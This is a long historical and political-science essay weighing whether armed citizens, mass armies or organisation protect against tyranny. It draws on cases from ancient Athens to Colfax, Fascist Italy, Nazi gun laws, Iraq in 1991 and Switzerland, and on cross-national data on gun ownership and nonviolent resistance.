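Athenian rowers resisted a coup in 411 BC, when a group of oligarchs seized power in the city while the fleet was at the island of Samos. The crews and soldiers held an assembly, dismissed the generals they distrusted and elected new ones. The oligarchs fell about four months later, after a naval defeat and quarrels among themselves, and full democracy returned the next year. The men at Samos were numerous, and Athens could not fight without them. They were also in one place, used to voting, and able to choose their own commanders.

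### Knights, pikes and muskets

The mounted knight and the stone castle fit the price theory fairly well. Quigley estimates that in the impoverished early Middle Ages, it took more than a hundred peasants to support one mounted fighter. The peasants had almost no say in government. Yet kings were often weak, because barons owned the expensive weapons and could hold out in their castles. Magna Carta, which English barons forced on King John in 1215, allowed 25 of them to seize the king's castles and lands if he broke his word. This was an arms-balance arrangement, but only for a few dozen families. The price of weapons helps to explain who could resist the king, but expensive weapons did not necessarily give kings unlimited power.

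A bigger difficulty is that infantry began beating knights long before mass democracy. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that longbows, pikes and guns were challenging cavalry from about 1200 and had clearly succeeded by 1500, and asks why democracy had not appeared by then.

A few places gained some self-government. Flemish townsmen on foot defeated French knights at Courtrai in 1302, and craft guilds, which had supplied many of the soldiers, won seats in town governments afterwards. Swiss peasants and townsmen beat Austrian knights and ran their own cantons. But Swiss pikemen also hired themselves out to the kings of France, and Spanish pikemen fought for the Habsburgs. In England, where commoners practised archery, rebels entered London in 1381 and got Richard II to promise an end to serfdom. He revoked the promise within weeks, once the rebels had gone home,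 the kind of broken bargain that Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts.

Quigley answers that early guns remained expensive and hard to use for more than four hundred years, so they could not have brought democracy. This may explain the sixteenth century, but it explains the eighteenth less well. By then Orwell's simple flintlock musket was standard in European armies, and Frederick the Great of Prussia gave it to his peasants without giving them a share of power. American rebels carried much the same weapon in the 1770s. Firearms also suited kings because musketeers took much less time to train than knights or archers, so they were easier to replace.

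### The mass army

In the usual account, the French Revolution of 1789 made subjects into citizens who fought for their nation, and other countries had to arm their own people to keep up. *Cliometric Approaches to War*, Eloranta and Hoffman's review of the economic history of war, also treats the revolutionary and Napoleonic wars as a turning point. HistoryNet adds that growing populations and poorer prospects for young men supplied the recruits.

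Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested whether armies grew after 1789. They used 443 country-years between 1600 and 2000 in which one of thirteen great powers was at war. They compared each country with itself, so a permanently large country such as Russia could not distort the results. They found no general increase after 1789 in army size or in the share of the population under arms. After 1859, when France first made major military use of railways, wartime armies were about two million men larger on average. The share of the population in uniform rose by 2.1 percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6 per cent.

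Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because it had to live off the surrounding country or carry its food in wagons. In the study, every additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. Accounting for track removed most of the jump after 1859, which suggests that railways or something closely tied to them caused it. Railways can feed an army but not a fleet, so comparing Britain's army with its navy provides another check. Between 1813 and 1917, the number of British sailors grew by a little over 150 per cent, while the number of soldiers grew by 1,231 per cent.

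France did raise a larger army in the Revolution, with about 732,000 men in 1794, twice the peak of 1747. But its army in 1918 was more than six times as large as Napoleon's in 1812. France had also already used conscription at times since 1636, and Napoleon let wealthy men pay for substitutes. The article published in 2014 keeps the conclusion that the Revolution was no watershed for mobilisation. This doesn't rule out a political effect. Onorato and colleagues also found that literacy, which they used as a stand-in for nationalism, was associated with larger armies where railway networks were extensive.

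Transport increased the number of soldiers that great powers used, and the number peaked in the two world wars, when artillery, tanks and aircraft were making warfare more expensive than ever. In the same period, many countries gave the vote to all men and to many women. This fits poorly with the price theory, because if expensive weapons favour despotism, fewer people should have been able to vote.

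The same study provides some evidence against the participation theory. After 1970 the great powers' wartime armies shrank by more than a million men on average, and the share of people they mobilised fell back to roughly its level before 1859. Onorato and colleagues suggest that precision weapons made large armies less useful, although their evidence for this is weaker and disappears when they exclude both world wars. Democracy spread rapidly over the next three decades even though rulers needed fewer soldiers. Andreski's defenders can reply that people who already have the vote are hard to deprive of it, but that doesn't explain why Spain, Poland and South Korea became democracies after 1970.

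### Did soldiers earn the vote?

Onorato and colleagues note that a handful of countries adopted universal suffrage in the context of the First World War, and Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war widened suffrage in Europe. In the clearest example, Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all men, and to most women over thirty, in 1918.

In other countries the dates fit poorly. Onorato and colleagues date universal conscription, under which rich men could no longer buy their way out, to 1868 in Austria and 1873 in Japan. Austrian men got equal votes 39 years later and Japanese men 52 years later. In France, men could vote from 1848, but universal service began only in 1905. Prussia began universal conscription in 1813, but until 1918 it elected its own parliament under a system that gave wealthy taxpayers' votes far more weight. Denmark and the Netherlands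 gave more people the vote during the First World War, although both stayed neutral.

The evidence on taxes is better. Earlier research by Scheve and Stasavage, which the army study cites, linked the mass wars of the twentieth century to markedly heavier taxes on the rich. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. When the state could conscript poor men's sons, it was hard to argue against taxing the rich more. But a government can raise taxes on the rich without giving anyone more power over it.

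Democracy may also lead to mass armies, rather than only the reverse. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies mobilised a share of their population about 1.3 percentage points larger than other regimes did, after controlling for railways, wealth and population. They take this as some evidence that political rights make it easier to raise an army. If so, part of the link between voting and mass service exists because voters are more willing to fight.

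One-party states show that high military participation can go with very little freedom. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) lists 6 soldiers per thousand people in Argentina, which had recently fought a war over the Falkland Islands. Communist Yugoslavia had about twice as many and Cuba four times as many. Konstantinidis describes conscription as a basic bargain between a state and its people, and counts Athens and Frederick's Prussia among the examples. Unlike the Athenians, who could vote on the terms, Prussian peasants had to accept whatever the king offered.

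### Skilled fighters and replaceable recruits

Another commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* thinks the mass-army story is backwards. He argues that people win liberty when the best fighters are a class of trained yeomen rather than interchangeable, untrained peasants. The yeomen must be numerous enough that a ruler needs a vote to find out what they want, and wealthy and educated enough to organise and demand it. His main example is the hoplites. This is close to Harrington's view that a citizen soldier needs his own land.

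Skill helps fighters bargain, because a ruler can't quickly replace men who took years to train. Athenian rowers fit this part of the theory, since rowing a trireme in battle took long practice, but most of them had little property. British conscripts of 1916 fit it badly, because they went to France after a few months' training and the army replaced them by the hundred thousand, yet the survivors could vote in 1918.

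Skilled fighters who win power may also keep it for themselves. The Mamluks of Egypt were slave soldiers whom the sultan had bought as boys, and they were expert horsemen and archers. They took the throne in 1250 and ruled for more than 250 years without giving ordinary Egyptians a share in government.

Yagil Levy, an Israeli scholar of the military, asks why some groups gain more from military service than others. He explains the difference by convertibility, a group's ability to turn the power it gains from service into civilian rewards, above all rights. Participation is only one of five variables he uses to explain convertibility. More than a million Indian soldiers served overseas for Britain in the First World War. In 1919 Britain granted India a very limited reform but extended emergency powers there, and the massacre at Amritsar took place the same year. British workers who had fought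 in the same war had trade unions and a party in Parliament to press their claims.

### Price, numbers or organisation?

Of the three explanations, the weapon's price has the weakest support. Both free and unfree states used hoplites and flintlock muskets, triremes cost a lot, and democracy kept spreading after 1945 as weapons became more expensive. Price still matters at the extremes, since hardly any peasants could have afforded a knight's equipment.

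The number of fighters is a better explanation, particularly for Athens and for Britain in 1918, because a ruler who needs more soldiers stands to lose more if they refuse to fight. But Prussian peasants, Cuban conscripts and Indian volunteers were numerous too. They lacked an organisation of their own that could make a demand and hold out for it, such as the assembly at Samos, the Flemish guilds or the British unions. Quigley admits that his table focuses more on weapons than on the organisations that used them. In the same introduction, he blames America's failure in Vietnam on killing individuals without breaking up their organisation.

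This judgement rests on cases, because no study described here compares all three causes. Organisation is also hard to measure. The fairest test is whether it existed before the conflict, as the guilds and unions did, since otherwise a group may be called well organised simply because it won. An army is highly organised, but the ruler normally supplies the organisation and picks the officers. Soldiers occasionally replace it with their own. After the Petrograd garrison mutinied in early 1917 and the tsar fell, soldiers throughout the Russian army elected committees. Before the end of the year the Bolsheviks, supported by many of those soldiers, had begun to build another dictatorship.

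## What happened when armed people faced oppressive rule?

The militia that fought British troops in Massachusetts in April 1775 had spent the winter preparing. An elected provincial congress, meeting in defiance of the royal governor, had taken over the militia, bought powder and asked towns to keep companies of "minutemen" ready to march at short notice. When about 700 regulars went to Concord to destroy the stores there, several thousand militiamen turned out within a day and chased them back towards Boston. The British had 273 men killed, wounded or missing, and the Americans had fewer than a hundred.

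Madison's theory describes that day well, but not the rest of the war. Militiamen usually served for a few weeks or months before going home to their farms, and many ran when regulars came at them with bayonets. In September 1776 George Washington told Congress that depending on them was "resting upon a broken staff". Congress agreed to raise a longer-serving regular force, and this Continental Army did most of the fighting in the large battles. The militia was more useful in the countryside, which it held for the rebels whenever the British army moved on, partly by intimidating neighbours who supported the king. About 60,000 loyalists eventually left the country.

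The rebels also depended on foreign help. In the first two and a half years of the war, roughly nine-tenths of their gunpowder was imported or made from imported saltpetre, much of it shipped through France. When the last major British field army surrendered at Yorktown in 1781, Washington had about as many French soldiers as Continentals, and a French fleet had kept the Royal Navy from rescuing the garrison.

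Britain's rulers had less to lose from defeat than most dictators would. Lord North, the prime minister, lost his office, but nobody in London expected to be hanged, and the House of Commons could vote to stop attacking. The new republic kept both slavery and the elected assemblies that the colonies already had.

### Colfax and Athens

In 1873 the armed defenders of an elected government in Louisiana lost to a private army. Both parties claimed to have won the 1872 state election, and Black Republicans occupied the courthouse in the town of Colfax to protect the new local officials. EBSCO's *United States v. Cruikshank* describes the defenders as Black citizens and militia members and the attackers as a white paramilitary group. Some defenders had served in the Union army, but many had only shotguns. The attackers, among them Confederate veterans, had better rifles and a small cannon. They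 drove the defenders from a shallow trench, set fire to the courthouse and shot men who tried to surrender, then killed prisoners that night. The constitutional historian Leonard Levy writes in *Cruikshank, United States v. 92 U.S. 542 (1876)* that there were several hundred attackers and that they murdered about 100 people. Three white men died.

The federal government prosecuted some of the attackers under the Enforcement Act of 1870, which made it a crime to conspire against citizens' constitutional rights. The indictment had 32 counts, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Cruikshank Et Al*, but the jury convicted only three men. Joseph Bradley, a Supreme Court justice who sat at the second trial, thought even these convictions were invalid. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *United States v. Cruikshank* (2025), he held that the federal government could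 protect such rights only after a state had violated them, and that the charges failed to allege a racial motive. The full court agreed in its 1876 *Cruikshank* decision. A commentary from Oxford University Press concludes that the ruling made it difficult, if not impossible, to prosecute white supremacist killers in the South under federal law.

Federal force had worked while the federal government was willing to use it. President Grant sent troops into South Carolina in 1871, and mass arrests broke the Klan there. According to Teaching American History's *United States v. Cruikshank*, the government brought 879 prosecutions under the Enforcement Acts in 1871 and 1,960 in 1873, then grew reluctant to bring more. In September 1874 several thousand members of the White League, another paramilitary group, defeated the police and state militia in New Orleans. They held the state's buildings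 for three days and left when federal troops arrived. Louisiana's Republican government fell in 1877, when federal troops stopped protecting it. The number of registered Black voters in the state dropped from more than 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

Black people made up about half of Louisiana's population, so they did not lose because they were outnumbered. Better rifles might have saved lives at Colfax, and armed families sometimes drove off night riders. But their white opponents could get better rifles too, and they had more money, more experienced officers and, increasingly, the sympathy of local courts.

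In Athens, Tennessee, armed citizens defeated a corrupt local government. When veterans returned to McMinn County after the Second World War, a political machine was running it through the sheriff's office. The veterans ran their own candidates in the August 1946 election. On polling day the sheriff's armed deputies threw out the veterans' observers, shot and wounded a Black voter, and took ballot boxes to the county jail. Veterans took rifles from the local armoury and besieged the jail overnight, using dynamite. The deputies surrendered before dawn. Nobody died, and the veterans' candidate became sheriff.

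Gun-rights advocates often cite the "Battle of Athens", in which armed citizens did get an election counted. However, their rifles came from a public armoury, and they had recent military training and an organised slate of candidates. They faced a few dozen deputies, and neither the state nor the federal government intervened to protect the local political machine. The veterans' political league soon fell apart, and within months some of its leaders complained that a new machine was replacing the old one.

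### Italy's private army

The Fascist squads that terrorised northern Italy between 1920 and 1922 were also mostly private citizens, many of them veterans, who said they were defending the country against socialist tyranny. Workers had occupied factories in September 1920, and farm labourers' unions controlled hiring across much of the Po Valley. Landowners paid for squads to break the unions. The squads travelled by lorry from town to town, beating or murdering organisers and burning union halls, cooperatives and newspaper offices. The police often stood by, and some army officers supplied weapons.

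Some Italians fought back against the Fascists. In Parma, in August 1922, a few hundred men of the Arditi del Popolo, an armed anti-fascist group, built barricades with the help of working-class residents. They held off several thousand Fascist squad members until the squads withdrew and the army took control. But the left's national leaders gave such groups little support. The Socialists had signed a truce with Mussolini the year before, and the Communists had told their members to stay out of the Arditi del Popolo.

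Mussolini's squads marched on Rome in late October 1922. They were short of weapons and food, and the garrison could probably have stopped them. The prime minister drafted a martial law decree, but King Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign it and made Mussolini prime minister instead. Mussolini then turned the squads into a state militia, and by the end of 1926 he had banned all other parties.

The state had a stronger army than the Fascists' private one but failed to use it against them. The Fascists only had to defeat their opponents one town at a time, bringing in reinforcements by lorry, so they did not need to disarm the whole public before they took power.

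### Germany's weapons laws

American campaigners against gun control often say that Hitler made the Holocaust possible by registering Germany's guns and then confiscating them. They have supported this with a quotation in which he celebrates full gun registration, but it is probably fake, according to *On Gun Registration, the NRA, Adolf Hitler, and Nazi Gun Laws* (Harcourt, 2004), a law professor's comparison of the German statutes.

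Germany's strictest gun law came before the Nazis. In January 1919, during a communist uprising, the new republic ordered everybody to hand in all firearms. The Freikorps, private units that the government used against the communists, kept theirs, and many of their members later became Nazis. In 1928 the republic replaced the ban with a law that required a permit to acquire a gun. The police could issue permits only to people of "undoubted reliability", and each permit normally covered one gun. Carrying a gun required a separate permit and proof of need, and the law denied both permits to "Gypsies".

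After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, he disarmed his opponents without a new weapons law. *Nazi Firearms Law and the Disarming of the German Jews* (Halbrook, 2000) describes how, drawing on police files and newspapers. In Prussia, the government enrolled about 60,000 storm troopers (the Nazi party's uniformed fighters) and members of an allied veterans' league as auxiliary police and gave them revolvers. Police and storm troopers searched the homes of communists, Social Democrats and Jews. The closest thing to a weapon they found at Albert Einstein's country house was a bread knife. In April the police chief of Breslau cancelled Jews' gun permits on the grounds that Jews could not "be regarded as trustworthy". The 1928 weapons law had left such judgements to the police.

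The Nazi weapons law of March 1938 made it easier for most Germans to get guns. They no longer needed a permit to acquire a rifle, shotgun or ammunition, though most still needed one for a handgun. Holders of annual hunting licences and many Nazi officials no longer needed a permit even for a handgun. The minimum age fell from 20 to 18, and a permit to carry a gun lasted three years instead of one. But the law barred Jews from making or selling guns, and it let the police ban anyone they thought hostile to the state from owning one. Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, had been planning such a law since 1933. According to an analysis of an early draft, the government could relax the rules for "the population faithful to the state" once enemies of the state had no weapons.

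In the autumn of 1938, Berlin's police used official records to help disarm the city's Jews, and by early November they had taken 1,702 firearms. In October they caught Alfred Flatow, an Olympic gymnastics champion, with guns he had registered in 1932 (Halbrook 2009). On 11 November, just after the Kristallnacht pogrom, Interior Minister Wilhelm Frick banned all German Jews from owning firearms, clubs or blades.

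Halbrook and Harcourt agree about most of these facts. Harcourt concludes that the Nazis were more permissive than the republic towards Germans they trusted. But he calls it absurd to label the regime as for or against gun control when it disarmed Jews and then murdered them. Halbrook replies, in effect, that the relaxed rules meant little when the police could disarm anybody they disliked. Halbrook seems right about how the law worked in practice, and the Flatow case supports his warning that a dictatorship can use a democracy's gun records. Neither man is a historian, and Harcourt ends by asking historians to study the subject, because the standard works on the period hardly mention it.

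Halbrook also suggests that history might have gone differently if many more Germans had owned guns, but his evidence for this is much weaker. He retells the historian William Sheridan Allen's account of Northeim, a town where the Social Democrats' paramilitary wing planned to get weapons and crush the local Nazis. Its members waited for an order from Berlin that never came, and having rifles at home would not have changed that. It would also have been hard to arm the Social Democrats through an open market without arming the storm troopers, who numbered about 400,000 by the end of 1932, four times as many men as the German army. Jews were less than one per cent of the population, and most of their neighbours would not have fought for them.

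### The Warsaw Ghetto

Alex Kozinski, a US appeals judge whom Harcourt quotes, made a similar argument in 2003 about the Warsaw Ghetto. A few hundred Jewish fighters with hardly any weapons had held off the German army there for almost a month. Kozinski inferred that the Nazis would have found it much harder to deport six million Jews who had rifles.

In the summer of 1942 the Germans sent about 265,000 people from the Warsaw ghetto to the Treblinka death camp, and perhaps 60,000 remained. In January 1943 Jewish fighters fired on the guards during a new round-up, and the Germans stopped it after four days. Many residents believed that resistance had worked, and they built bunkers. The Polish underground, impressed by the fighting, gave the fighters a few dozen pistols and some grenades.

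On 19 April 1943 the Germans came back to empty the Warsaw ghetto. About 750 fighters, with pistols, petrol bombs, home-made grenades and very few rifles, drove the first column out. Jürgen Stroop, the SS general in command, then used about 2,000 men a day to burn the district down block by block. In mid-May he reported that fewer than 20 of his men had died and that he had caught or killed more than 56,000 Jews. A few dozen fighters escaped through the sewers.

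The fighters had not expected to win. They wanted to choose how they died and to give others time to hide. They did choose how they died, and they gave some people time to hide, but they could not save the ghetto. Most of their opponents were SS men and police, so Kozinski also overstates how much of the German army they held off. In 1944 the Polish Home Army rose in Warsaw with tens of thousands of fighters. It lost after 63 days, and well over 100,000 civilians died. Poland's regular army of about a million men had held out for only five weeks in 1939.

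Rifles did save Jews who had somewhere to go. In the forests of what is now Belarus, the Bielski brothers led an armed group that sheltered about 1,200 Jews, many of them too old or too young to fight, until the Soviet army arrived. The group depended on thick forest, food from local farmers and an alliance with Soviet partisans.

### Iraq in 1991

Guns were common in Iraq throughout Saddam Hussein's 24-year rule, particularly among rural tribes, and the regime gave more to people it counted on. But his several security services watched the army, the tribes and one another, so an Iraqi with a rifle could seldom know whom it was safe to talk to. After the American invasion of 2003, the occupation authorities let Iraqis keep rifles as powerful as a Kalashnikov at home. The campaigners nevertheless often list Saddam beside Hitler, and a 2002 letter to a Syracuse newspaper, which Harcourt cites,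 names him among the rulers who registered their people's guns and then took them.

Saddam Hussein's defeat in Kuwait gave Iraqis a signal they could act on without having to trust anyone. In March 1991 retreating soldiers rebelled in Basra, and the revolt spread within days. At the revolt's height, the government had lost control of 14 of Iraq's 18 provinces. The rebels in the mostly Shia south had rifles and weapons captured from the army, but no common command. The Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops, remained loyal and attacked them with tanks, artillery and helicopters, killing tens of thousands of people. American forces nearby did not intervene.

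The Kurds in the north also lost their cities at first, and more than a million people fled. But they had organised parties with experienced fighters, and in April the United States, Britain and France sent troops to create a safe zone and began air patrols. Iraqi forces pulled out of much of the region that autumn, and the Kurds held an election in 1992. By 1994 their two main parties were fighting a civil war.

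This is a better comparison than most because both groups rose against the same ruler in the same month. Foreign aircraft and troops probably made the largest difference, though the mountains and longer experience of guerrilla war also helped the Kurds. None of these advantages had much to do with how many households owned a rifle.

### Switzerland and the problem of missing cases

Switzerland, unlike Iraq, is supposed to be a case where an armed people prevented an attack. Most Swiss men serve in a militia army, and many keep their service rifles at home between periods of training. In September 1939 the country mobilised about 430,000 soldiers from a population of 4.2 million. The German army planned an invasion in 1940 but never carried it out.

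The prospect of a long fight in the mountains was probably one reason Germany did not invade Switzerland. But Germany was also getting machine parts, loans and a safe rail route to Italy from the Swiss, who could have blown up the Alpine tunnels, and Hitler was more interested in the Soviet Union. There is even less evidence that Swiss rifles have deterred a dictator at home than a foreign invader, since it is hard to name anyone who seriously tried to become one. In Geneva in 1932, young militia conscripts fired on a crowd demonstrating against fascists and killed 13 people. Switzerland's armed male citizens also denied women the vote in national elections until 1971.

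Cases like this cannot settle the argument, because deterred tyrannies are missing from the record. Suppose 100 would-be tyrants face armed populations and another 100 face unarmed ones. In the first group 30 decide not to try, and in the second 10 do. Armed populations then defeat 7 of the 70 who try, and unarmed populations defeat 9 of the 90. A historian who looks only at the conflicts will find that the people won 10 per cent of the time in both groups and may conclude that weapons make no difference, even though they prevented 20 attempts.

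The missing cases can also make weapons look better than they are, because armed groups deter people from exercising their rights as well as deterring tyrants. Black Louisianans who stayed away from the polls after the Colfax massacre are as hard to find in the records as generals who gave up on a coup.

Famous uprisings are a poor sample for another reason. People remember Concord and Athens because the rebels won, and Warsaw because of the fighters' courage, but few outside the area remember village revolts that an army quickly crushed. Rulers also choose whom to attack, and they may disarm people because they already intend to persecute them. In that case, comparing how armed and unarmed groups fared is misleading, because the unarmed groups had more dangerous enemies to begin with.

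Rulers' private papers supply some of the missing evidence. Halbrook found that in 1933 Frick thought a full reform of the weapons law should wait until the regime no longer had "to fear extensive armed riots". This is direct evidence that even the Nazis worried about guns in private hands, but the worry led them to search more houses rather than govern more gently.

### What the winners had in common

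The winners in these cases usually had an organisation before the fighting started. Massachusetts had its provincial congress, the Athens veterans had their candidates and the Kurds had their parties, whereas the rebels of southern Iraq had to improvise. But organisation can also hold people back if members will not act without orders and their leaders hesitate, as happened with Northeim's Social Democrats.

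A stronger power usually had to help the rebels, or at least leave them alone. France helped the Americans, Allied forces protected the Kurds, and rebels in Syria and Myanmar have depended heavily on support from across their borders. The governor of Tennessee left Athens alone. At Colfax, no help arrived in time. Weapons helped the Bielski group survive long enough to be rescued, which may be the most that weapons can do for a small persecuted minority.

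Much also depended on how hard the ruler's forces would fight and whether they obeyed. Britain could stop fighting and still survive, while Saddam Hussein expected to die if he lost, and his best troops stayed loyal. In Italy the army never received the order to fight.

These conditions can also help armed groups that oppose freedom. Mussolini's squads had organisation, rich backers and a state that would not use its army against them, and Louisiana's White League had much the same after 1877. Where elected government followed an armed victory, people had usually practised it beforehand, as the American colonists had in their assemblies.

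## What do comparisons across countries and campaigns show?

Almost anyone can find a few uprisings that support their view of guns. Political scientists try to avoid this selection bias by comparing many countries at once, or every large uprising they can find. The simplest approach is to check whether countries with more privately owned guns are freer.

The usual source for gun ownership is the Small Arms Survey's *Civilian Firearms Holdings, 2017*, which estimates the number of guns in almost every country. For democracy, the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate countries and combines their answers into a Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores for 2025.

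| Country | Civilian guns per 100 people, 2017 | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 120.5 | 0.57 |
| Yemen | 52.8 | 0.04 |
| Serbia | 39.1 | 0.21 |
| Uruguay | 34.7 | 0.79 |
| Germany | 19.6 | 0.78 |
| Iraq | 19.6 | 0.22 |
| Japan | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| North Korea | 0.3 | 0.01 |

Germany and Iraq have the same rate of gun ownership, and Japan has the same rate as North Korea. A country can evidently be free with few guns or unfree with many, but guns could still make freedom more likely. The averages only slightly support this. Among countries with a V-Dem score, the ten with the most guns per person average 0.53 and the ten with the fewest average 0.47. Both groups are freer than the average country, which scores about 0.37.

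Supporters of gun rights have found a stronger pattern. The American Spectator describes a study in which Kopel, Moody and Nemerov divided countries into five groups by gun ownership. The most heavily armed group had the most freedom, but countries with a medium number of guns did not differ from those with few. ThinkProgress, which campaigned for gun control, reports no correlation between ownership and democracy in *Civilian guns do not prevent tyranny*. Guns might protect people only above some high level of ownership, but the most heavily armed countries also include rich democracies with many hunters, such as Finland and Canada.

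Pepinsky (2012), in *Policy Analysis without Causal Identification*, checked whether wealth and democracy could explain the link. He compared gun ownership in about 160 countries with ratings of state terror on a five-point scale, where 5 is best. Countries with twice as many guns had ratings about 0.12 points better on average. After he allowed for income and democracy, the estimate fell slightly below zero and was no longer statistically significant. The link also disappeared when he used a different set of terror ratings and an index of civil liberties.

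### Why the correlation cannot settle cause

Matt Glassman, a friend whose defence of gun ownership Pepinsky was testing, pointed out that guns might protect against tyranny by keeping a country democratic. If so, controlling for democracy hides their main benefit, because it compares democracies only with other democracies.

How a country is governed can also affect how many people own guns. Dictators may disarm their subjects, while a government that feels secure can risk letting people keep guns. Both would make guns look more protective than they are. Civil war makes them look less protective, because people in a country like Yemen arm themselves when the state is too weak to protect them. Guns are then common in some of the worst-governed places, even if they did not cause the bad government.

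The gun figures are also rough. Karp (2018), in *Estimating Global Civilian-Held Firearms Numbers*, warns that such numbers "can only approximate reality". The Small Arms Survey uses surveys of the public only for the United States and some European countries. Elsewhere it relies on experts or on comparison with similar countries, which is why it gives the same estimate, 16.7 guns per 100 people, for Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

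Revisions to estimates of gun ownership can be large. The Dish's *Can Guns Really Protect Us From Tyranny?* (2013) quotes a post in which Joshua Keating contrasted Tunisia, which had 0.1 guns per 100 people and overthrew a dictator in 2011, with Bahrain, where an uprising failed despite 24.8 guns per 100 people. The 2017 estimates are 1.1 for Tunisia and 12.8 for Bahrain. Keating's contrast still holds with these figures, but the results of a statistical study that used the older ones might not.

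Neither side relies on a study that isolates the effect of guns on tyranny. Pepinsky doubts that even a good one would settle whether guns protect Americans from it. The United States had 88.8 guns per 100 people in his data, far more than any other country, so comparisons with other countries can't show what would happen if American ownership fell to 50. He still thinks the evidence should make people less confident that guns prevent tyranny, because many countries with far fewer guns are at least as free from state terror. That seems reasonable, though the comparison is weak evidence against a small effect.

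Recent American experience is some evidence against the argument. According to V-Dem, the country's democracy score fell by 24 per cent in a single year, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st. Nord and colleagues found the largest decline in Congress's ability to restrain the president. If these ratings are right, nearly 400 million private guns did not prevent the decline. But V-Dem's experts saw little change in the quality of elections. A defender could reply that guns deter a president from cancelling an election, even if they can't stop him from ignoring Congress.

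### How Chenoweth and Stephan counted campaigns

Other researchers have studied what happens once people resist. The Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019) reports that the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who had studied terrorism and revolutions, suspected in 2006 that only force had achieved major political change. After a workshop raised doubts about this, Chenoweth and Maria Stephan spent two years collecting data.

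*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a region. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that when governments used violence against their opponents, nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully.

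Stephan and Chenoweth found the nonviolent campaigns in books and articles on protest, then asked experts what was missing. They took the violent ones mainly from a database of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Both methods miss small failures, such as a protest movement whose leaders are all jailed within a week or a rebel band that the army wipes out in its first month. They acknowledge this problem and worry particularly that it makes nonviolent campaigns look too successful.

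A campaign counted as a success only if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. One that won significant concessions short of its goal, such as limited autonomy, counted as a partial success. Campaigns still going on in 2006 counted as failures, which understates the success of guerrillas who were slowly winning.

Stephan and Chenoweth offer several reasons for the difference. More people will join a movement that doesn't ask them to kill or risk being killed in battle. Shooting unarmed people can turn the public and foreign governments against a regime, and soldiers may be more willing to change sides when the opposition isn't trying to kill them. If these reasons are right, weapons could lower q, the chance of overthrow, even while they help a crowd fight.

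The evidence that nonviolent campaigns win over soldiers is mixed. Large-scale defections more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success under repression, and they occurred in 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of successful violent ones. But in a test of all campaigns together, nonviolent methods did not make defections significantly more likely. Peace Magazine gives most of the credit to the size of the movement.

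### Falling success rates

Both methods have since become less successful. According to Peace Magazine, Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Nonviolent campaigns used to be about twice as likely to succeed as violent ones, and are now about four times as likely. The falling success rate of peaceful protest is therefore not in itself a reason to take up arms, because the success rate of armed revolts fell by a larger proportion.

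Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) blames both cleverer governments and changes in the movements themselves. In an earlier account, Waging Nonviolence (2017) reported that governments have learned to keep the elite loyal and to infiltrate and divide the opposition, while many newer movements lack experience. Greater brutality seems a less likely explanation, though the evidence is mixed. Peace Science Digest reports that governments used some lethal violence against 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, up from 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006, but that mass killings had become rarer.

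### Riots, armed wings and harder opponents

Kadivar and Ketchley have criticised the division into violent and nonviolent campaigns, as has Anisin, because many campaigns labelled nonviolent included riots or armed wings. Stephan and Chenoweth accept that the labels are simplifications. They counted a campaign as nonviolent if it was primarily nonviolent, and as violent if its members committed a significant amount of violence. South Africa's African National Congress used both methods, and Nepal's successful protests of 2006 followed a ten-year Maoist insurgency.

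Counting campaigns with riots as nonviolent could greatly affect the measured success rate of nonviolent campaigns. Suppose that 30 out of 100 nonviolent campaigns included riots, and that 53 of the 100 succeeded. If 20 of the campaigns with riots succeeded, their success rate was 67 per cent, against 47 per cent for those without. If only 10 succeeded, the rates were 33 and 61 per cent. Chenoweth thinks violence on the fringes of a campaign usually does harm, and lists it among the possible reasons for the recent decline in success rates.

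Even if riots help campaigns succeed, that is weak support for private guns, because rioters mostly use stones and petrol bombs, which a government can't prevent people from getting. It would show that some disorder frightens rulers, as the work on suffrage reform suggests, but not that rifles frighten them more.

Another objection is that people take up arms against the worst governments, where peaceful protest is hopeless. This alone could produce the whole result. Suppose weak governments give way to 60 per cent of campaigns and strong ones to 20 per cent, whatever methods their opponents use. If 80 per cent of peaceful campaigns face weak governments but only 15 per cent of violent ones do, then 52 per cent of peaceful campaigns and 26 per cent of violent ones will succeed, almost exactly what Stephan and Chenoweth found.

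Such extreme sorting is unlikely. Peaceful campaigns often faced ruthless opponents too, and the statistical tests allow for how democratic the government was. But a democracy score does not measure how much a ruler would lose by giving in. Peace Science Digest reports that mass killings occurred in 68 per cent of violent campaigns between 1955 and 2013, compared with 23 per cent of nonviolent ones. To some extent, rebels probably faced more murderous governments to begin with, and governments probably also killed more people because the rebels were armed. The advantage of peaceful methods may therefore be smaller than two to one.

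The data also classify campaigns by what campaigners did rather than what they owned. Serbia's movement against Slobodan Milošević in 2000 counts as nonviolent, but Serbia has one of the most heavily armed populations in the world, and some of the demonstrators who drove to Belgrade had brought guns. Police deciding whether to obey orders may have considered that the crowd could use them. A campaign can therefore count as a success for nonviolence even if private weapons helped it.

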